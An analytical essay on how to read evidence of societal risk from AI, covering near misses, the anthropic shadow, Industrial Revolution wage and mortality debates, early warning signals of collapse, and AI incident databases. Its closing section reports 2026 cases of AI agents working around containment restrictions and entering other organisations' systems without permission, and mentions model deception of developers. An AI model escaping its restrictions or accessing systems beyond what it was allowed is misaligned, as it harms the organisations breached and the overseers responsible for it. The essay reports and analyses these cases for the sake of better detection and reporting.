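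How each near miss ended is more informative. In 1979, officers could check what the computers showed against independent warning sensors. In 1983, much depended on one officer's judgement, and another might have judged differently. An investigator can ask how many more things would have had to go wrong before missiles were launched. The answer would be evidence about how the next alarm might end, and the same question can be asked about the AI near misses of 2026.

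People are often poor at drawing this lesson. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers treat near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them, even though the statistical risk may not have changed. In one experiment, they gave all the participants the same data on failures but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses were more willing to take the risk.

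Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People tended to underestimate the danger if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more likely to take precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. Tinsley and colleagues limited the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, excluding last-minute heroics. By that definition, the 1983 alarm is a near miss only if Petrov was on that shift by luck.

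Feeling somewhat safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an observer thinks the chance that a false alarm causes war is either 50% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. After one alarm passes without war, the probability that the 50% figure is correct falls from 50% to 34%. But if the observer had not known that such alarms happened, learning of one should also raise the estimate of how often they occur. The estimate of overall risk may therefore rise or fall, but people who treat the near miss as a plain success make only the first adjustment, which lowers it.

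### What survivors can see

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the years since, so survivors in a very dangerous world might still find no catastrophe in their past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make the deadliest disasters seem rarer than they are. They called the histories that nobody could live to observe the "anthropic shadow".

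Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. Anyone who took 9% as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

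If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we can draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly cause extinction. They therefore reject the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived more energetic cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years.

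Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already proposed a way around the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If disasters that sterilise planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. But Earth formed relatively late. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this puts the yearly risk of a collapse of the physical vacuum, which is one such disaster, below one in a billion.

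In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is necessary. He agrees that survivors' records make the risk look lower than it is. But survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

If we add 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10% instead of 50%, 900 of them have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the other 100. A woman living on one of the planets at first thinks it is equally likely to be either kind. Once she takes into account that she is alive, the probability that it is a dangerous one falls to 38%, because 550 of the 1,460 inhabited planets are dangerous. If she then finds no eruption in its past, the probability falls to 36%, or 500 out of 1,400. An astronomer watching from a safe distance, who could have seen any outcome, would also reach 36% after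 seeing no eruption.

Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but it stays quiet during these tosses. Once the man has counted the heads, he can learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once people have counted past eruptions, they can learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal.

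Some of the remaining disagreement concerns how people should reason about their own existence. In comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, Trammell compared two standard rules. Under the first, people reason as if they were a random observer among all who actually exist, and under the second, they give extra weight to possible worlds with more observers. In a simple case with one planet, both rules gave 36%. Lukas Finnveden replied that the first rule gives 38.5% with two planets, although he doubted that the effect is ever large in practice. The full shadow would remain only if people compared themselves solely with others at the same point in history, and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for that.

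Thomas has the better argument, but the dispute matters little for nuclear war or for AI so far. Most nuclear wars would probably leave people alive to record them. If the chance of a nuclear war over the period was 50% and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* would give a correction of only about 6%.

Extinction caused by AI would leave no survivors, so the shadow would apply in full. But four years provide so little evidence that ignoring them makes little difference. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk of extinction is 10% a year and an 80% chance that it is 1%. If Thomas is right, four years without extinction should lower the 20% to about 15%. If the shadow hides all the evidence from those years, it stays at 20%.

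Survivorship can be a much larger problem when researchers choose which cases to study. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were fairly unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the evidence for it would be much stronger. Researchers who study how societies came through earlier upheavals can make the same mistake if they include only those that survived.

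## The Industrial Revolution and earlier collapses, judged with hindsight

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it did so without revolution or collapse. Yet after almost two centuries, and with records that nobody had put together at the time, historians still disagree about how ordinary people fared from about 1780 to 1850. If measures conflict this badly for a finished transition, they will probably conflict for one in progress too.

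### Real wages

Historians usually measure workers' living standards by the real wage, which is money earnings divided by an index of the prices workers paid for food, rent, fuel and clothing. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein made new estimates of earnings and prices for manual workers, men and women, from 1770 to 1870. He then allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of urbanisation. By his estimate, the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

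Gregory Clark is much more optimistic. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he traced building workers' wages over almost 800 years and found no trend before 1800. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* (2010), he concluded that real wages grew faster than output per person from the Industrial Revolution onwards. By his account, unskilled workers gained the most. Nicholas Crafts reports in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that Clark's real wage series rises by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while Feinstein's rises by 12%.

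Much of this gap comes from prices. Robert Allen, another economic historian, compared the two price indices in *Pessimism preserved* (2007). He thought some of Clark's changes were improvements but many made the index worse. His new index, built from the best parts of both, showed real wages rising 18% from 1780 to 1840, close to Feinstein's estimate.

The number of days people worked each year is also uncertain, so a builder's annual income can't be reliably calculated from his daily wage. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017) criticised Clark for assuming that the number never changed. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf avoided the problem by using payments to workers hired by the year. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. But some historians think that the working year grew longer in this period, and a family that earns more by working more days gains less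 than the rise in its income suggests.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf, and Allen's combined index makes the pessimists' case stronger than the optimists'. Still, growth of 12% over sixty years is about 0.2% a year, and growth of 46.5% is about 0.6%. Historians have argued for decades over a difference of less than half a percentage point a year, too small for anyone at the time to notice from one year to the next.

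### Output per worker against wages

A slow rise in wages looks worse if output is growing quickly. In 1845, Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) uses his name for the period when output per worker grew and wages barely did. According to the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

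Allen explains both periods by the need for capital. New machines, factories and cities required heavy investment, so the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their growing profits. By about 1850, investment had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with output. If Allen is right, the shift of income towards profits that Engels condemned financed the growth that later raised wages. Allen's model reproduces the main trends without the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain, which other historians blame.

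Clark disputes the output figures as well as the wages. He thinks output per person grew by 29% between 1760 and 1860, while Crafts had estimated 73%. Clark's figure depends on his belief that people evaded the income tax in 1801 more than earlier historians had assumed, which would mean the economy was larger at the start. He inferred this from rents on land and houses owned by charities. Allen replies that those were rents on new leases, which rose sooner than average rents during the wartime inflation.

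Crafts makes a different objection. He first corrects the 46% to 39%, using Allen's own method, then points out that money wages can be converted into real wages in two ways. Dividing by the prices of what workers bought shows how well they could live, while dividing by the prices of everything the country produced shows how much of the output went to them. The two results diverged because cotton cloth and other manufactures became much cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on other things.

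The table uses Crafts's figures, with Allen's price index for what workers bought. Each number is the percentage gain since 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Earnings, at the prices workers paid | Earnings, at the prices of what Britain produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 1820 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| 1830 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| 1840 | 43.9 | 27.1 | 39.8 |
| 1850 | 54.3 | 48.9 | 65.3 |
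| 1860 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 67.1 |

Someone who looked only at the data up to 1830 would find that output had grown 1.7 times as much as workers' buying power. By 1850, the gap had almost closed. In the last column, earnings almost match output in 1830, are slightly behind it in 1840 and are ahead of it from 1850.

The two methods also produce different estimates of who received the income. Allen and Crafts both put labour's share of national income at 55.8% in 1800. By 1860, it had fallen to 44.4% in Allen's estimates but risen to 60.2% in Crafts's. In Crafts's account, profits grew at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Crafts's method is better for dividing up national income, and the data he needed did not exist when Allen wrote. The standard of living is better measured using the prices that workers paid, and by that measure there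 was a pause in its growth, though a shallower one than Allen first described.

Crafts adds that even a nearly flat wage may have been an achievement. Population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the pre-industrial economy could have supported without wages falling. On the pre-industrial pattern, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%, but wages rose by 11.6%. That rise looks disappointing compared with the growth in output, but not compared with what would have happened without industrialisation.

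In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen still holds that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while wages became more unequal. He finds the same pattern in Britain and the United States since the 1970s. Wages have therefore lagged behind output at least twice, and a century of broad gains followed the first time, so lagging wages alone are a poor guide to how a transition will end.

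### Height and early death

Average height measures living standards without relying on prices. Children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults, so the height of a 20-year-old recruit is evidence about conditions over the previous two decades.

*Height, Health and History* (Floud, Wachter and Gregory, 1990) used the records of military recruits and of poor London boys whom a charity sent to sea. It found that height increased for generations born up to about the 1820s, then fell for those born over the next few decades. *Heights and Living Standards of English Workers During the Early Years of Industrialization* (Nicholas and Steckel, 1991) used the records of convicts transported to Australia, and found that English men born after 1780 were getting shorter. The two studies therefore show opposite trends for men born between 1780 and 1815.

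Neither recruits nor convicts were a random sample of the population. If civilian wages rise, tall and healthy men have less reason to join the army, so the average height of recruits may fall while the country gets richer. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017), Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz compared studies of many populations and found that heights fell during industrialisation mainly in samples of this kind. Falling height among volunteers could therefore reflect hardship or better jobs elsewhere.

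Mortality figures are harder to misinterpret. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national average. Wages in those cities were often higher than in the countryside, so workers who moved there for better pay could shorten their lives.

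Evidence on mortality in England is thin before 1837, when civil registration of deaths began. In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020), Romola Davenport agreed that mortality rose in the 1830s, especially among children aged one to four. But she found the rise in many kinds of places, not only industrial towns, and linked it to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. If she is right, some of the harm that seemed to come from industrialisation came from an epidemic that happened at the same time.

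National averages can also mislead when people are moving. Suppose life expectancy is 30 years in the cities and 41 elsewhere, and 10% of babies are born in cities. The national average is 39.9 years. If life expectancy then rises by a year in both places while the share of babies born in cities grows to 30%, the average falls to 38.7, because a larger share of babies are born where life expectancy is lower.

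None of these measures covers what a day's work was like. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) cites the historian E. P. Thompson's point that automation pushed workers into unhealthy factories, where employers watched them closely and left them little autonomy. A weaver who had set his own hours at home lost that freedom when he took a factory job, even if his wage stayed the same. This loss is closer to disempowerment than poverty is, and historians have no yearly data on it.

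### What an observer in 1830 could have known

In 1829, the poet Robert Southey blamed the manufacturing system for degrading the poor in a book of imaginary conversations with Thomas More. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the book in the *Edinburgh Review* in January 1830. He argued that people should judge the system by statistics, and pointed out that spending on poor relief was lower in manufacturing districts than in farming ones. He also argued that people were living longer, and predicted that by 1930 a population of fifty million would be better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day.

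Macaulay was right about the long run, and Britain's population in 1931 was about 45 million. But his evidence was weaker than he thought. Spending on poor relief in farming districts was high partly because, as Allen notes, the system paid men to stay in the countryside, so it reflected local policy as well as need. Death figures came largely from parish registers, which missed many burials. And if Szreter and Mooney are right, life expectancy in the big cities was about to drop by six years.

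Neither writer could have consulted the table above, because there were no national accounts. The income tax had prompted several people to estimate national income around 1800, but Parliament abolished the tax in 1816. The census, taken every ten years since 1801, counted people but did not measure what they could afford. Crafts relies on annual output estimates that historians did not publish until 2015.

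An observer in 1830 could have learned much more from particular groups than from the average, which shows a small gain since 1770. Handloom weavers first gained from the new spinning machines, which gave them cheap yarn to weave. By Crafts's figures, their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Power looms then took their work, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. For a weaver who started work in 1805, the transition was a disaster. In the autumn of 1830, farm labourers began smashing threshing machines, which had taken away their winter earnings.

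Even so, an observer could not have judged from the weavers' ruin how the country would fare. Over the same period, the number of lower-middle-class families more than doubled, from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. An observer in 1830 would also have concluded that steam, the technology people now associate most with the period, mattered very little, because it had hardly affected the economy by then. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and that its largest effect came almost a century after James Watt's patent of 1769.

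### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some researchers look at how quickly a society recovers from setbacks rather than how well off its people are. A boat with too much cargo on deck may still float upright, but it rolls back more slowly after each wave. Ecologists have found a similar slowing, which they call critical slowing down, in lakes and other systems close to a tipping point, where a small push can cause a large and lasting change. A society might likewise take longer to recover from poor harvests or small wars as it becomes more fragile.

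A simple model shows what to look for. Let *x* be the distance of a population from its normal level, and suppose that it changes each year by the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise

The number *a* is the share of any gap that remains a year later. If a bad harvest leaves the population 10% below normal, *a* is 0.5, and nothing else happens, the gap shrinks to 5% after one year and 0.3% after five. If *a* is 0.9, the gap is still 5.9% after five years. At the tipping point, *a* reaches 1, and the population no longer returns to normal.

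Nobody can observe *a* directly, but it leaves two traces. The first is autocorrelation, the degree to which each year's value resembles the last, which in this model equals *a*. The second is variance, the average squared distance from normal. Last year's variance contributes *a*² times itself to this year's, and the noise adds its own, so in the long run the variance is

variance of the noise / (1 − *a*²)

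Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times that of the noise, because the system absorbs each shock more slowly and the effects accumulate.

Variance alone is weak evidence of lost resilience, because doubling the size of the shocks quadruples it even if resilience hasn't changed. Autocorrelation avoids that problem but needs a lot of data. Estimating an *a* of 0.5 to within 0.1 takes about 300 observations. Monthly data for the four years since AI chatbots came into wide use would provide only 48, leaving a margin of about 0.25. The method also assumes that resilience declines gradually, so it would give no warning of a sudden blow from outside.

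Archaeologists have records long enough to look for early warning signals of collapse. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan (2016) studied nine regions of Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. Populations there grew quickly after farming arrived and later collapsed. The researchers estimated population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave behind more material to date. In seven of the nine regions, autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse. The researchers ran simulations and concluded that dating errors were unlikely to have produced these signals.

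Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used more precise data. Tree rings can show the year when builders cut a timber, so the researchers could track construction in the American Southwest year by year. Pueblo societies went through several periods of building that ended in upheaval, and in the late 1200s people abandoned much of the region. The researchers found that recovery slowed before repeated upheavals. Archaeological evidence of growing violence, and sometimes growing inequality, supports their view that these societies were becoming fragile. But the upheavals happened to related peoples in one region, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

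Both teams chose societies that they already knew had collapsed or changed radically. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had warned about selecting cases this way in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems whose resilience never declined but which sometimes crossed a threshold by chance. Among the systems that crossed it, the usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have. A system that crosses a threshold by chance tends to move in the same direction for a while first, and the resulting run of similar values looks like slow recovery.

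The Neolithic study therefore provides only one of the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. The signal appeared in 78% of the societies that collapsed, but the study doesn't show how often it would appear in societies that did not. If that second rate were 10%, the ratio would be 7.8, and an observer who began with a 20% estimate of the chance of failure should raise it to 66%. If the rate were 50%, the ratio would be about 1.6, and the estimate should rise only to 28%. Measuring the rate would require applying the same test to many long periods that ended without a collapse.

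### Turchin's forecast

In February 2010, Peter Turchin, who had moved from studying animal populations to history, published a letter in *Nature* called *Political instability may be a contributor in the coming decade*. He predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe, with a peak in the United States around 2020. He based the prediction on stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, rising public debt and a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees. He also wrote that societies can avert such a crisis.

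Turchin's theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, combines hardship among ordinary people, competition for elite positions and the financial weakness of the state. His political stress index multiplies the three, so each makes the others more dangerous. The index measures wages relative to output per person, much as the argument over Engels' pause does, because Turchin thinks people resent falling behind even when they are not getting poorer.

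In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020), Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the prediction against an international database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Because Turchin had published his forecast in advance and given a date, which few theorists of history do, it is better evidence than an explanation of unrest written afterwards.

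It is still only one forecast. Laura Spinney reported in *Nature* in 2012 that many historians doubted whether history follows general laws. Even if it does, the forecast's value as evidence depends on how likely the unrest was if Turchin's theory is wrong. Unrest can rise for many reasons, and the decade included the aftermath of a financial crisis, the spread of social media and a pandemic. These affected all of the countries at once, so the countries cannot count as separate successes. If the theory gave an 80% chance of rising unrest and a forecaster without it would have given 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. Someone who gave the theory a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 29%. The prediction was also only of unrest, which a society can survive, and the database largely counts events that newspapers reported.

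The British case shows that the index would be hard to score even with many more cases. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin describes the decades after 1819 as a time when Britain came under severe strain but avoided revolution. He credits reforms, such as the extension of the vote in 1832 and the repeal of the grain tariffs in 1846, along with mass emigration. If he is right, a high reading in 1830 would have been a correct warning that people acted on, but a sceptic could call it a false alarm because no revolution followed.

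## Counts of AI incidents

The two main public counts of harm done by AI also depend on news reports. Editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. Both counts have risen steeply, but they would probably have risen whether or not society was getting better at handling AI.

### Two ways of counting

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that he began work on the database in 2018 because aviation and nuclear power systematically collected records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes. Anyone can submit a news report. Editors decide whether an AI system played a large enough part in the event, then merge all reports of it into one numbered incident. The database includes near misses as well as actual harm.

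The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents in the news, without needing submissions. A news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels each of the rest as an incident if AI led to harm, as a hazard if it plausibly could, or as unrelated. The harms that count are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The models then classify each event's articles too, and the event takes the most common label. Finally, another model merges duplicates.

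Automation produces a much longer list. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, while the AI Incident Database had only reached number 1,828 two months later. But in May 2026, the monitor's hazards included a planned trial of self-driving buses with staff on board, a conference speech about AI risks, and a proposal for talks between the United States and China to prevent AI crises. Warnings and diplomacy like the speech and the proposed talks are part of how a society copes with danger, but the monitor adds them to its hazard count.

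### The trend

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also gives monthly incident counts from the OECD's monitor, which peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

It is too early for a 2026 total, but the database is growing faster. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, reviews the new entries every three months. Atherton (2025) listed 101 for August to October 2025 in *AI Incident Roundup*. His roundups in February, May and August 2026 listed 108, 109 and 148, and editors had added another 210 by mid-November. These figures show when editors added an incident, which may be years after it happened, so they are a poor guide to how much harm AI did in 2026.

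Even an accurately measured rise in AI incidents would be weak evidence that a society is failing, because growing use of AI would increase incidents in surviving societies too. Suppose the count would rise in 95% of failing societies and 90% of surviving ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and an observer who began with a 20% estimate of failure should raise it to about 21%.

### The denominator problem

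To judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, we need to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Nobody records the total use of AI, so the answer depends on which substitute we choose.

One possible denominator is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it at 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which implies about 155 in 2023. The rate was therefore about 155 incidents per 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 45 in 2025. It fell by about 70% even though the number of incidents more than doubled.

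The number of weekly users is a crude measure of AI use because it counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who leaves dozens of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running all night. Many victims of AI incidents are not users, since a person can lose money to a deepfake or be hit by a robotaxi without ever having opened ChatGPT.

For rare and severe harms, the rate per user can be badly misleading, because a single capable user could start an epidemic however many harmless users there are. Suppose each user has a one in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With 100 million users, we should expect 0.01 catastrophes a year. If better safeguards halve the risk per user while the number of users grows eightfold, the expected number rises to 0.04 a year, four times as many as before. The same problem affects war deaths per head of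 world population.

The OECD finds that AI incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". But the volume of AI news doesn't depend only on how much people use AI, because reporters also write about share prices, product launches and lawsuits. If incidents doubled while AI news tripled, their share would fall by a third.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed businesses about AI incidents rather than relying on the news. The share of organisations reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may therefore be increasing within a constant share of organisations rather than spreading to more of them. The survey excluded China, though, and companies can only report incidents they notice.

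### What news reports leave out

Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some of the harm, and people submit only some of the coverage to the database. Journalists can also lose interest as a type of harm becomes common. In May 2026, the OECD listed a report from Venice about a woman being treated for addiction to a chatbot, which was the first such case in Italy, but a hundredth case would be much less likely to make the news.

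Changes in the kinds of harm reported are hard to interpret. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use of AI, often for scams, had grown eightfold since 2022. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some get a smaller share of coverage than before. A theme's share could fall because the harm is rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

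The AI Incident Database is also biased towards English-language news. Atherton has tried to correct this by searching the Balkan media, but this introduces other distortions. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, he searched back through the local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

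The definition of an AI incident also changes over time. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The AI Incident Database includes a January 2026 case in which a navigation system sent a double-decker bus under a low bridge in Washington state. Applying the same standard to satellite-navigation mistakes of the 2010s would probably make the totals for those years much larger. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years keep changing, and that discussions in 2024 produced no agreed standard for a "serious" incident.

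Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, but McGregor points out that a written record of harm can be used against them in court. They often keep complaints and bug reports instead, which engineers can learn from but outsiders rarely see. Private settlements may also forbid victims to discuss their claims.

A total also doesn't show how severe the incidents were. One entry from the summer of 2026 is about a machine that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony. Another is about a targeting system reportedly implicated in a deadly strike on a primary school. Each counts as one incident, as does a Taiwanese scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

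Researchers at MIT are trying to grade the incidents with language models. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers first rated ten incidents for the severity of ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least that well. Models may therefore be able to replace people for this job, but the result doesn't show that anyone can yet grade severity reliably.

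Incident counts are a particularly weak measure of gradual failure because some harm never takes the form of an incident. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told Booth that losses of privacy and rights can add up to serious harm even when no single event stands out.

### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish they catch, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

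Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 60 are on both. The second list contains 60 of the first list's 300, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 400 entries imply a total of 2,000. In general,

total = (entries on the first list × entries on the second) / entries on both

The two lists have 640 different incidents between them, so they miss an estimated 1,360.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident any more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from the news violate that assumption, because a famous incident is more likely than an obscure one to be on both. Suppose there are 4,000 incidents, 400 of them famous. The first list has 120 famous incidents and 180 obscure ones, and the second has 160 famous and 240 obscure. By chance, they would share about 48 famous incidents and 12 obscure ones. The lists would again have 300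 and 400 entries with 60 in common, so the formula would again give 2,000, half the true number.

Even the 4,000 would include only incidents that reached the news. If journalists reported one in four, the total would be 16,000. Using two lists in different languages could make the estimate too high, because they would share few entries even if together they included nearly every incident. The best remedy is a list compiled from sources other than the news, such as court records or insurance claims. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor.

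### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting it on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976, the American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

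A safer airline can file more incident reports than a more dangerous one. Suppose one airline has 1,000 dangerous incidents a year and its pilots report 10% of them, while another has 400 and its pilots report 90%. The safer airline files 360 reports and the more dangerous one files 100. Since crashes are almost impossible to hide, investigators can compare the number of reports with the number of crashes. If reports rise while crashes do not, pilots are probably reporting a larger share of incidents.

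McGregor wants AI companies to adopt the same blameless approach, but he concedes the network of shared databases he hoped for has not appeared in eight years. For now, he advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave competitors and the public as ignorant as TWA was. One alternative is a site run by the non-profit MITRE where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

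### Duties to report

Governments have begun to require reports of some AI incidents. The EU has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI, its term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices.

| Law | Who must report | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Without undue delay |
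| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2027 | 72 hours |

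Unlike news reports, these laws should provide accounts from the people who know most about a failure, including some failures that no journalist would have discovered. California's law also covers certain near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. For severe harms, the reports filed under these laws could also serve as the independent list that capture–recapture needs.

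The European and Californian reporting duties will reveal little about ordinary harm because, as both Booth and McGregor point out, they cover only the most serious cases. Scams and political influence operations, which made up 52 of the 148 entries in Atherton's August roundup, would mostly fall outside them. The public will not see much either, because California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

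An empty register could mean that no serious incidents happened or that companies failed to report them. Even if every company complies, the numbers will probably be too small to show a trend quickly. If California received three reports a year on average and the underlying risk never changed, about one year in twelve would still have six or more.

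## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and correction

A count of incidents gives equal weight to a breach stopped within an hour and one that goes unnoticed for months. Reports on individual incidents can show who noticed the problem, how long that took, whom they told and what changed afterwards. Several such reports appeared in 2026, after AI agents being trained or tested entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

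### From access to disclosure

| Case | Unauthorised access | Disclosure | Time between | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face published on July 16; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 | 5 days, and 9 to trace | The victim |
| Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI's agents) | June 18 | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | 84 days | Australia's prime minister |
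| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Google's test | May | Google confirmed it about September 19 | About 4 months | The press |

Each interval includes the time taken to notice the incident and the time taken to report it, and better monitoring would shorten only the first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned in August that an unreleased model had accessed non-public Medicare statistics in June, and emailed a publicly available government address on September 10. The company therefore took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days to find out, and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it.

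About two weeks after the email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays inside the government too. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information.

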